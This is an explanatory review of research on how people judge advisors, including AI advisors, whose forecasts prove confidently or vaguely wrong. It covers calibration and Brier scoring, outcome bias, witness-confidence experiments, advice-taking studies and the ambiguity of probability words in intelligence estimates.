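# How people assign blame to AI advisors that were confidently wrong and vaguely wrong

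## What it means to be confidently or vaguely wrong

An AI advisor is a computer system that people consult before making a decision, such as a chatbot that answers medical questions, a program that estimates whether a borrower will repay, or a tool that forecasts demand. Its answers often concern things nobody knows for certain, so some turn out wrong. An advisor is confidently wrong when something it called highly probable, or stated without qualification, turns out to be false. It is vaguely wrong when it gave a loosely worded forecast, with no probability, that suggested a different outcome from the one that occurred. Psychologists, organisation researchers and lawyers have studied how people react to such failures, mostly with human advisors. Developers can influence how much confidence an AI system expresses, so these reactions may affect how they design its answers.

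Suppose a small firm asks an AI assistant whether a shipment of parts will arrive by noon on Friday. The assistant might say there is a 90% chance, a 60% chance, or that the parts will "probably" arrive. The firm promises the finished goods to a customer, the parts arrive the following Tuesday, and the customer cancels. Each answer leaned towards arrival and looks wrong by Friday afternoon, but the answers differ in confidence and in precision, which are easy to confuse.

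The level of confidence is how likely the advisor thinks the event is. It is higher in the 90% answer than in the 60% one, but it can't be determined for "probably" because readers attach widely different numbers to the word. The format is whether the advisor gives the chance as a number or in words. An advisor could express the same high level as "90%" or as "almost certainly", so a study that compares reactions to "90%" with reactions to "probably" varies both the level and the format.

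Precision is how narrow the stated chance is. "60%" is more precise than "50–70%", though both have the same midpoint. Numbers are usually more precise than words, but not always. The firm learns almost nothing from "between 10% and 95%", while if a company publishes a glossary that defines "likely" as 60–80%, the word is as precise as that range.

Forecasts also differ in how easily people can check them afterwards. "By noon on Friday" picks out a definite event. If the assistant had warned of "a 90% chance of disruption in the coming weeks", the forecast would have been nearly uncheckable despite its exact number, because people could argue indefinitely about what counts as disruption. Friedman notes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of how national security officials judge uncertainty, that the line between success and failure in national security is often subjective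 and that officials rarely state explicit probabilities. "The parts will probably arrive by noon on Friday" is only partly checkable. If the parts are late, people can see that the forecast pointed the wrong way, but they can't calculate by how much because "probably" doesn't specify a number.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between an advisor's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. If a calibrated advisor gives each of a hundred shipments a 90% chance of arriving on time, about ten should be late. If all hundred arrive on time, the advisor should have given higher numbers. Among a hundred forecasts made at 60%, about forty should be wrong.

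One late shipment therefore cannot show that 90% was a bad estimate. Friedman describes a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and loses. The general's judgment may have been flawed, or he may have been unlucky. The standard test is to collect many forecasts made at 70% and check whether about 70% of them come true. If shipments are independent of one another, a calibrated assistant that makes ten forecasts at 90% has a 65% chance of at least one miss. Six or more misses in twenty such forecasts would be stronger evidence of poor calibration, since a calibrated assistant would miss that many only about 1% of the time.

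A single miss is still some evidence against an advisor, and a confident miss can be stronger evidence than a hesitant one, so some extra suspicion of the confident advisor is justified. Friedman collected 63,130 probability judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials, drawn from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. The officials were answering surveys, so this figure describes their intuitions, not their agencies' finished assessments. Suppose the assistant is either calibrated or as overconfident as those officials. A miss at 90% is then 4.2 times as likely from an overconfident assistant (42% against 10%). If the firm initially thought there was a one in ten chance that the assistant was overconfident, Friday's miss should raise that to roughly one in three. A miss at 60% is weaker evidence because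 even a calibrated forecaster is wrong 40% of the time at that level. It can favour a rival explanation by a factor of at most 2.5, compared with 10 for a miss at 90%.

The Brier score measures how far a forecast lay from what happened. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

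Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the worst score, 1, only by being completely certain and wrong.

| Answer | Score if the parts arrive on time | Score if they do not | Average score if the stated chance is the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Probably", read as 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| "Probably", read as 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.13 |

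The 60% answer scored much better than the 90% answer on this one shipment. An answer of "probably" can't be scored until somebody assigns it a number, and the choice of number can more than double the penalty.

Over many shipments the comparison can reverse. If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect an average score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

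The term *q*(1 − *q*) reflects how uncertain the event is, and no choice of *p* lowers it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for stating a probability other than the true one, so a forecaster that wants a low score does best to report exactly what it believes. If such shipments arrive on time 90% of the time, an assistant that always answers 90% averages 0.09, and one that always answers 60% averages 0.18, even though the more cautious assistant scores better on every late delivery. Overconfident forecasts score even worse. At the hit rate of Friedman's officials, forecasts of 90% average about 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%.

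Calibration alone does not make an advisor useful. If 60% of the firm's shipments arrive on time, an assistant that answers 60% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. An assistant that sorts the same shipments into two equal groups, and correctly gives one a 90% chance of arriving on time and the other a 30% chance, is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score of 0.15.

### Judging a forecast by its result

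The firm that lost its customer has no such record, only one late delivery. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result has no bearing on how good the decision was. People who don't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. To isolate the bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave participants the relevant odds and told them that the decision maker had known nothing more.

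In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated fifteen medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to perform a heart bypass on a man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, the gap was 0.70. Participants rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. They rated the two equally in the rest, and many said they had remembered an earlier answer and repeated it. The researchers later asked eight participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven had also rated decisions more highly when they turned out well.

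In medical cases, people may suspect that the outcome reflects hidden skill, so another of the experiments used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Participants knew the odds and rated a man who turned down a certain 200 dollars for an 80% chance of 300 dollars. On a scale from −30 to 30, his average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, even though the odds were the same in both cases.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, so the effect does not depend on a handful of students. Unlike the original participants, most of these thought that outcomes *should* count, and only 44 thought they should not. Those 44 still rated failures lower, but "bias" may be the wrong word for the majority,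 who seem to be applying a standard they would defend. In both studies, the person being judged had made the decision. An advisor gives a probability that someone else acts on, which may weaken the effect or redirect it.

### Blame, credibility, reliance and liability

Participants in these experiments rated the quality of a decision, not blame. Baron and Hershey deliberately avoided asking about blame because punishing people more for worse consequences can be a sensible policy. It is usually hard to find out what those people knew.

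Blame is a judgment that someone is at fault for a bad outcome. Researchers measure it by asking how much blame a person deserves, usually on a numbered scale. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, warn against asking about "responsibility" instead, because people use that word for causing an event, for having a duty to prevent it and for being to blame for it. Whether the person could have foreseen the harm also affects answers about responsibility less than answers about blame. In the bypass replication, Aiyer and colleagues found that participants held decision makers *more* responsible for successes than for failures, 6.01 against 5.51 out of 7, even though people aren't blamed for successes.

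Credibility is how trustworthy and expert an advisor seems, and researchers measure it by asking people to rate those qualities. Baron and Hershey measured something similar when they asked 29 people to predict a physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Failure lowered the prediction by only 3.4 points on average.

Reliance is how far people act on advice, regardless of how much they say they trust it. To measure it, researchers need to give people a choice, preferably one with a price. In the last of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was picking card decks for both of them. They said whether they would let the classmate pick again, at prices from receiving 5 dollars to paying 5 dollars. For 58 students, the classmate had first drawn from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one; the other 53 read about the reverse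 order. Among the 58, after two losses, 12 became less willing to delegate and 3 more willing; after two wins, 13 became more willing and 1 less. Yet the classmate who lost had reasoned better, because drawing a losing card from an unknown deck is a reason to switch, while drawing a winning card is a reason to stay.

Liability is a legal finding that someone must answer for a harm, normally by paying for it. Courts reach it through the elements of a claim such as negligence, and experimenters imitate them by having mock jurors divide fault in percentages, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

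People can make one of these judgments without making the others. After learning that an unannounced strike held up the truck, the firm might stop consulting the assistant without blaming it. Or it might blame the assistant bitterly but keep using it because the alternatives are worse. A court might award nothing for an answer that everyone considers careless if the firm would have made its promise without it.

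Outcomes also seem to affect some measures more than others. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) cites a meta-analysis in which the severity of an accident had an average correlation of only 0.17 with blame. Those studies compared worse accidents with milder ones, whereas Baron and Hershey compared failure with success, so the results do not conflict. Still, a large effect on decision ratings may not mean an equally large effect on blame.

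### From a bad outcome to blame

Malle and colleagues' path model describes how people get from a bad event to a judgment of blame. When people notice that something has gone wrong, they ask whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent acted on purpose. If the act was intentional, they consider the agent's reasons. If the harm was unintended, as with most failed forecasts, they ask whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and then whether the agent could have (capacity). Capacity includes being able to foresee the harm and to avert it. People normally consider obligation first because a person's role is often obvious, while finding out what the person knew takes work. When Guglielmo and Malle let participants ask anything they liked about a bad event, they asked about cause, intention and reasons in the predicted order. There is less evidence on obligation because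 most experiments hold it constant. This research also concerns human agents rather than AI advisors.

The model has no separate step for stated confidence, but confidence could matter at each of the steps for unintended harm.

To judge causation, people would ask whether the firm would have promised the goods without the forecast. A forecast of 90% may have persuaded the firm to make the promise, whereas 60% might have led it to arrange a second supplier. People may also take confidence as a sign of knowledge. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments in which people saw a knowledgeable actor as more of a cause than an ignorant one who acted identically, because they could imagine more ways the knowledgeable actor could have changed the result. The experiments varied what the actor knew, so applying their results to stated confidence is a guess. Blame may work differently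 when the advisor is a machine, because Malle and colleagues hold that an agent is open to blame only if it can understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them. People who doubt that a chatbot can do this may instead blame the developer, the company that built it, or the deployer, the organisation that put it to use, much as they blame the owner of a loose dog that bites a child.

Confidence probably bears most directly on obligation. *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) treats confidence as a commitment, in which a speaker who sounds sure invites the listener to accept the claim and stakes a reputation on it. The paper gives the example of a witness who confidently identifies the wrong man because the man has an identical twin. In its experiments, which measured trustworthiness rather than blame, strong evidence restored trust in a speaker who had been confident and wrong,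 and weak evidence damaged trust in a speaker who had been confident and right. If blame works similarly, an advisor that answers "90%" is obliged to have good grounds for that figure rather than to be right.

At the capacity step, confidence could count for or against the advisor. A 90% forecast suggests that the advisor had good information and should perhaps have foreseen the delay, but the firm also learns from it that there is a 10% risk. The assistant could not have made the truck go faster, but it could have averted some of the harm by warning the firm. A forecast of 60% is a substantial warning. Some of the blame may then move to the firm, because it could foresee the delay itself. From "probably", the firm learns that the parts might be late but has to guess how seriously to take that possibility. If the assistant's own estimate was 60%, it withheld information that the firm could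 have used.

In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a response to the path model, Spellman argues that blame and causal reasoning may repeatedly influence each other. On that view, an owner who is already furious about the lost customer might see the 90% as more decisive than it had seemed on Monday. Malle and colleagues report four studies that are evidence against the stronger claim that people distort the facts to fit a wish to blame. Participants who had already blamed someone reduced their blame in response to mitigating facts as readily as they increased it in response to aggravating ones. An owner who behaved like those participants would blame the assistant less after learning that it had based its 90% on good delivery records.

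## How people judge advisors whose high confidence proves mistaken

Psychologists have two main accounts of how people treat a confident advisor. The confidence heuristic holds that people take confidence as a sign of knowledge, so they trust the surer advisor more. Under the calibration hypothesis, people judge advisors by how well their confidence matches their accuracy, so an advisor who was sure and wrong loses more credibility than one who was hesitant and wrong. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with human advisors, and it concerns credibility and reliance rather than blame.

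Two accounts predict that people will favour the confident advisor when nobody knows how good the advice is. In one, people simply prefer confidence. In the other, which Tenney's 2011 dissertation, *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*, calls a "presumption of calibration", people assume that others are good judges of what they know unless there is evidence to the contrary. Once an error comes to light, people who had presumed calibration have a reason to stop favouring the confident advisor, while those who simply prefer confidence will continue to do so.

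Confidence is a reasonable but unreliable sign of accuracy. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) points out that advisors' natural confidence often goes with accuracy, though the relationship can be weak or absent. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) describes an experiment in which pairs of people tried to identify the more accurate judge between them. They picked the right person only half the time but were on average 74% sure of their choice.

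In a 2004 study of two advisors who forecast whether stocks would rise or fall, Price and Stone found evidence for the confidence heuristic. The advisors always leaned the same way, but one added 15 percentage points to the other's probability. Participants preferred this overconfident advisor even though they saw how the forecasts turned out. Both advisors leaned the right way on 18 of the 24 stocks, and the overconfident one had the better Brier score on each of those 18, so a stock-by-stock comparison would have favored that advisor three times out of four.

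### Witnesses who make a mistake

The calibration hypothesis comes from research on courtroom testimony. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments by Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admittedly uncertain, and in half the versions was wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief left. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, but less credible when there was. They were as likely to return a guilty verdict when an uncertain prosecution witness made the mistake as when a confident one did not.

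That experiment had only about a dozen readers per version, but the pattern was the same in the second, which had 103 participants. Two witnesses gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, and participants at first favoured the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants switched to the unconfident one. The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but participants seem to have treated it as evidence of how far to trust the witness's confidence in general.

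In one of Pozzi and Mazzarella's experiments, 108 people read two accounts of a car accident from witnesses who disagreed about which car was at fault. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger, one confidently and one hesitantly. On a credibility scale from 1 to 6, participants initially rated the confident witness 4.38 and the hesitant one 3.79. When they learned that both had picked the wrong man, the confident witness's rating fell to 2.67 and the hesitant one's rose slightly, to 4.10. The share of participants who believed the confident witness's account of the accident fell from 63% to 22%. The effect size, which runs from −1 (every difference in ratings favours the hesitant witness) to 1 (every difference favours the confident one), went from 0.53 to −0.85.

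The hesitant witness in this experiment expressed doubt only about the claim he got wrong. He was sure about the accident and the weather, and participants learned that he was right about the weather. His selective doubt made him look like a good judge of his own knowledge. A witness who hedged every statement equally wouldn't have given that impression, so the result doesn't show that hedging protects an advisor in general.

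Tenney and colleagues also use "calibrated" more loosely than forecasters do. They use it to mean confident when right and unconfident when wrong. A reader can judge that from one or two statements, whereas forecasters need a long record to judge calibration.

Pozzi and Mazzarella cite related experiments that come closer to measuring blame. In these experiments, confident speakers who passed on false information received more punishment and lost more credibility than unconfident ones. In one of them, the confident speakers also fared worse than speakers whom people had trusted for another reason, such as a good past record.

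### When people have to look for the error

In the witness experiments, the researchers told everyone about the mistake. Sah and colleagues tested what happens when people have to find out for themselves. In their first study, where feedback was free, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs, and better guesses improved their chances of winning $100. After each guess, an advisor suggested a ten-pound range, and the participant could revise. The researchers invented four advisors, two claiming an average of 95% confidence and two claiming 30%. Within each pair, one was right about all of the first five photographs and the other was wrong about all five, by two to four ranges. Participants saw the true weight each time.

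At the end, participants rated the advisor's credibility on a five-point scale. Confident advisors scored higher than less confident ones when they were accurate (4.00 to 3.67) but lower when they were inaccurate (2.23 to 2.84). Accuracy affected ratings far more than the match between confidence and accuracy did. The reported test statistics imply that accuracy accounts for about 44% of the variation in ratings that the other factors leave unexplained, and the match for about 9%.

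Five misses in a row justified some of the extra penalty for the confident advisor. If the questions are independent, an advisor who is right 95% of the time would miss five in a row about three times in ten million, compared with about one time in six for an advisor who is right 30% of the time.

Participants' reliance followed a different pattern. Sah and colleagues measured how far each participant moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the participant's first guess and the advisor's:

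$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first guess}|}$$

On a scale where 1 meant adopting the advice completely, participants averaged 0.84 with accurate advisors and 0.54 with inaccurate ones, and the advisor's confidence made no reliable difference. People thought less of the confidently wrong advisor but didn't follow that advisor any less. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers or take their confidence at face value?*, suggest a reason other than leniency. Each advisor was always right or always wrong, so participants who knew which kind they had could gain nothing by also considering confidence.

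The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback. One group learned after each photograph whether the advisor had been right, another never learned, and a third could buy the information for one lottery ticket. People in the third group could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Weight on confident advice | Weight on unconfident advice | Reliable difference? |
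|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |

With free feedback, the confidently wrong advisor again got the lowest credibility rating, 2.39 against 2.98 for the unconfident advisor who was equally wrong. Without feedback, people rated confident advisors higher than unconfident ones, 3.54 against 3.20, whether or not they were right. People didn't fully trust confidence they couldn't check, since they gave a confident advisor who had proved accurate a much higher rating of 4.41. But they moved just as far towards the confident advice they couldn't check as towards confident advice from an advisor they knew to be accurate.

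Participants who had to pay for feedback bought it an average of 0.63 times out of five when the advisor was confident and 1.58 times when the advisor was not. 35% of those with a confident advisor bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of the others. Confidence therefore made the advice more persuasive and errors less likely to be discovered. Among participants who never bought feedback, the weight on advice was 0.83 for confident advisors and 0.42 for unconfident ones, while among buyers there was no difference. However, participants chose whether to buy feedback, so those who did may have been more sceptical to begin with.

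The firm whose parts arrived late learned how one forecast turned out without having to look. To find out how often its assistant's 90% forecasts come true, someone would have to check months of past deliveries, and these results suggest that people are least inclined to do that when an advisor sounds most confident.

### Why people accept advice that admits uncertainty

Even if confidence is persuasive, advisors can often admit uncertainty without losing influence. Woo describes experiments that Gaertig and Simmons published in 2018, in which people showed no dislike of advice that gave a range of outcomes or used cautious wording, and were more interested in returning to the advisor who gave it.

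Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, tested whether people act on advice that includes a confidence interval, which is a range with a stated chance of containing the answer. Across 12 studies, 17,615 people predicted sports results, deaths from COVID-19 or other people's answers to a survey, with money at stake. Some then saw only an advisor's best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants chose between their own number and the advisor's.

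The interval increased use of the advice in 11 of the 12 studies, significantly so in seven. The increase was usually small, about three percentage points in the sports studies. Only two studies described the advisor as human; the others attributed the advice to a statistical model. In one of those two, 1,233 people predicted hits in baseball games, and the interval raised the share of choices that went to the advisor from 31.1% to 35.4%. In the other, 1,959 people predicted survey answers, and the share rose from 34.8% to about 41% with either a 75% or a 95% interval.

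These results are compatible with the confidence heuristic, because an advisor who gives an interval is not necessarily expressing low confidence. Suppose an advisor thinks that a person in a photograph probably weighs about 165 pounds, with other possible weights spread around that figure in a bell curve. The advisor could report being 30% sure that the weight is within 5 pounds of 165, or 75% sure that it is within 15 pounds. Both statements can describe the same belief, but the first sounds more like a guess. Sah and colleagues' unconfident advisors always spoke in the first way, giving a narrow range and saying it was probably wrong, without indicating where else the answer might lie.

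People may also see an interval as a sign of competence. In the survey study, participants rated the same best guess as more accurate when it came with an interval (5.67 or 5.77 on a nine-point scale) than when it did not (5.37). Sports fans know that nobody can predict a total score exactly, so an advisor who seems to claim otherwise may look naive. Gaertig and Simmons also suggest that people can learn from an interval that their own guess is far off. In most of the studies, the effect was larger among people whose guess fell outside the interval, and in the survey study it appeared only among them.

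People still seem to reward precision when advisors compete. Gaertig and Simmons cite research by Radzevick and Moore in which people were more likely to choose advisors who gave more precise estimates. Giving an interval may therefore help an advisor when the listener's only alternative is their own opinion, but hurt when another advisor offers a more precise estimate. Gaertig and Simmons's 12 studies don't show how people react to a miss, because participants got no feedback on their forecasts. In three of the studies, some participants first saw how the advisor had done on earlier games, and this did not change the effect of the interval.

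### Whether the penalty restrains advisors

A loss of credibility will discourage overconfidence only if it outweighs what advisors gain by sounding sure. In Sah and colleagues' second study, where feedback was free, accurate advisors who claimed 95% confidence were rated 0.14 points more credible than those who claimed 30%, while inaccurate advisors who claimed 95% were rated 0.59 points less credible than those who claimed 30%. By a rough calculation, an advisor who cared only about these ratings and had to choose between the two levels should have claimed 95% whenever the chance of being right was above about 81%. Based on the first study's ratings, the threshold was about 65%.

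The threshold falls steeply if errors often go unnoticed. Without feedback, the confident advisors gained 0.34 points whether they were right or wrong. If people learn the truth only half the time, claiming 95% benefits the advisor on average whenever the chance of being right is above about 34%. These figures come from small differences between group averages, one of which was not statistically significant, and an advisor who could name any level might do better with an intermediate one. Even so, a penalty of this size looks too weak to make a self-interested advisor honest.

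Advisors seem to respond to such incentives. Woo describes studies by Hertz and colleagues in which two advisors competed to influence the same person. Advisors became more overconfident after the person picked their rival. Gaertig and Simmons cite Van Zant's work among the evidence that people overstate their confidence partly to make a good impression. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2023) describes a confidence "arms race" in politics, in which each candidate tries to appear surer than the others. When advisors compete like this, an honest one can lose influence long before anyone checks the forecasts.

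### When the penalty appears

Even when people know about an error, they may not hold the advisor's confidence against them. Doing so requires attention. The experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* compared adults with children aged five and six, and *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes one design. Two witnesses to an accident were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when right. Both then stated further facts with confidence, and participants chose whom to believe. Adults chose the witness whose confidence had matched the facts, while children chose the one who had been confident throughout. Adults who had to do a second task at the same time chose as the children did. According to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children used both confidence and accuracy to judge credibility, but not the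 relationship between the two.

The mismatch between confidence and accuracy may also need to be large before people penalize an advisor. Sah and colleagues' advisors differed by 65 percentage points and Price and Stone's by only 15, which Sah and colleagues offer as one reason Price and Stone found no penalty. They also note that participants in the earlier study didn't have to make their own forecasts and apparently had no money at stake, so those participants may have paid less attention.

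Stanciu and Fiser tested whether people can correct for a moderate mismatch between an advisor's confidence and accuracy. If an advisor has regularly overstated confidence by 15 points, a listener should reduce a claim of 85% to 70%, a figure the researchers call recalibrated confidence. A calibrated rival who claims 75% is the better choice. Sixty people watched pairs of fictional advisors guess the location of an alien over 120 rounds and saw the right answer every time. They then placed 60 bets, each on one of two advisors who disagreed.

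Between an overconfident advisor and a calibrated one, participants should have chosen the calibrated one even when that advisor sounded up to 15 points less sure. On average they switched at a difference of about zero, so they took both advisors' confidence at face value. Between a calibrated advisor and an underconfident one, they favoured the calibrated one slightly more than the advisors' stated confidence justified, although they should have leaned towards the underconfident one. They had clearly learned something from the 120 rounds, because when two advisors were equally confident but differed in accuracy, they adjusted by close to the right amount. In the end, 60% said they would rather work with the overconfident advisor than the calibrated one in future, which was not reliably different from an even split.

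Participants varied widely in how they treated the overconfident advisor, and they may have read the advisors' confidence differently because it was shown on a slider without numbers. The experiment still casts doubt on the idea that listeners simply discount the confidence of an advisor who tends to exaggerate. They may turn against an advisor who is flagrantly wrong and accept the stated confidence of one who is mildly overconfident.

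People also need a definite claim to hold against the advisor. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed through manner. According to a summary by the careers website Ladders, participants ranked possible work partners before and after learning that they had performed poorly. Partners who had claimed confidence in text messages fell below the unconfident ones, but those who had shown it on video, by speaking loudly and calmly and keeping eye contact, stayed ahead. Speakers who only sound and look confident have made no specific claim that can be proved wrong. Written advice lacks this protection because it can't convey confidence through voice or eye contact.

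Word choice also affects how much room a forecaster has for denial. A commentator named Adelman predicted that a war would be a "cakewalk". Predictions about the future normally leave some room for denial, but Meikle, quoted by Medical Xpress (2018), argues that this word left virtually none, because a single death would contradict it.

A good excuse can remove most of the penalty for being confidently wrong. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney followed up the 2007 witness studies with two more experiments in 2008 and concluded that credibility depends on whether speakers were justified in believing what they said. Pozzi and Mazzarella's experiment with the misidentified passenger repeated one of these. When participants learned that the man had an identical twin whom the driver also knew, the confident witness's rating rose from 2.67 to 4.07, about level with the hesitant witness's 3.94, and 63%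 again believed the confident account. The rating did not fully return to its original 4.38, whereas the 2008 experiment had found no lasting loss of credibility. In both experiments the researchers told participants about the twin, so participants didn't have to find the excuse themselves.

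## What vague probability words hide

A vague forecast can't be scored because its meaning can change. The advisor chooses a word to express a belief, and each reader interprets that word as a different probability. After the event, the advisor or the reader can choose whichever probability suits them.

### From a belief to a word and back

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, whose figures ran from 20% to 80%. They had all approved the phrase without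 realising that they disagreed about the odds.

In 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to invade their country at the Bay of Pigs. They reported that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to Friedman's *War and Chance* (2019), the officer who wrote the report meant the phrase as a warning, much like a C on a test, and later put the chiefs' actual odds at about three in ten. The defense secretary also recalled reading it as a warning. The head of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked, and Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed it. Most of these people described their readings after the invasion had failed, so their memories may have shifted. But the CIA was already citing the "fair chance" in support of the plan two weeks after the chiefs submitted their report.

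Some words cause much less trouble than others. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts' answers included these:

| Phrase | Most frequent answer | Share of analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
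| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Answers for "serious possibility" ranged from about 25% to 95%. The policy officers, who read such reports, tended to give lower numbers than the analysts, who write them.

People can disagree about what a probability phrase means even when it has an official definition. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz taken by more than 5,000 people, who differed most on the phrase "realistic possibility". British officials define it as a 40–50% chance. Interpretations also depend on the event being forecast. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on uncertainty in language, reports that people read the same expression as a higher chance when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

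### Choosing the meaning afterwards

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes "elastic redefinition", in which analysts who know the result deflect criticism by changing what they say a vague forecast meant. They can do this without being dishonest. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "fair chance" as a low probability if the event didn't happen and as a high one if it did.

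Suppose the firm's assistant calls a delay "unlikely" for many shipments, and readers take the word to mean anything from 5% to 40%. If a delay occurs, the Brier score is anywhere from 0.90 (for 5%) to 0.36 (for 40%). The last column below assumes that 20% of these shipments are delayed.

| Reading of "unlikely" | Score if delayed | Score if on time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
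| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| The advisor chooses afterwards | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| A critic chooses afterwards | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

An advisor who states a number in advance can't expect to score better than 0.16 on these shipments, even by knowing the true chance. One who uses a vague word and chooses which number it meant after each delivery averages less than half that. A critic who chooses the number afterward can make the same forecasts look worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Even if everyone kept the word to 10–30%, the range that most of Wark's analysts accepted, the score for a delayed shipment would still vary from 0.81 at 10% to 0.49 at 30%. These scores don't show whether choosing the number afterward also protects the advisor from blame.

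### Scoring vague forecasts anyway

To score a vaguely worded forecast fairly, somebody has to assign it a probability without regard to the outcome. Lehner and colleagues did this for 14 documents about international politics, including two declassified American intelligence estimates. They extracted 237 forecasts and asked several readers to write down the probability that the document conveyed for each one, ignoring their own opinions. Other people then researched whether each event had happened, seeing only a description of it and not the original forecast.

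They could determine whether 187 of the forecasts came true. The readers' average probability estimates were fairly well calibrated, differing from the actual frequencies by about 11 percentage points. Of the 51 forecasts that readers put at around 90%, 41 came true. Readers had worked on eleven of the documents after the forecast period was over, so hindsight could have made their estimates look better calibrated, but their estimates for the forecasts they read in advance were about as well calibrated.

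This method measures what readers understood, which may not be what the author believed. It also can't make a forecast checkable if the event is ill-defined. One document described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the chance of this happening at 70%, 50% and 30%, and the two people who checked disagreed about whether it had happened.

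### What vagueness costs in accuracy

Even if everyone understood a word in the same way, it would carry less information than a number. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) estimated the loss using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people about events such as elections and nuclear tests, made in a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. Forecasters had answered with percentages, which the researchers rounded to imitate less precise vocabularies. Analysts who write only "we assess" or "we believe" in effect divide the scale into two halves, so the researchers rounded every forecast above 50% to 75% and every forecast below 50% to 25%. They then calculated how much the rounding worsened the Brier scores on each question.

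| Vocabulary | Average worsening, all forecasters | Average worsening, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories ("we assess") | 31.4% | 562.0% |
| Three categories (low, moderate or high confidence) | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven categories as US intelligence defined them in 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost the most because much of their skill lay in telling very likely events from nearly certain ones. Rounding a forecast of 98% to 75% raises the score from 0.0004 to 0.0625 if the event happens. The percentage losses look so large partly because these forecasters' scores were already tiny.

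Ordinary forecasters lose very little accuracy by using seven well-defined terms instead of exact numbers. But this holds only if readers know the middle of each category, and Kennedy had no such guide. If the chiefs' 30% was right and a reader heard "fair chance" as 60%, the reader's expected Brier score would be 0.30 instead of 0.21, or 43% worse. Misunderstanding can therefore reduce accuracy far more than rounding does, and the study doesn't measure it.

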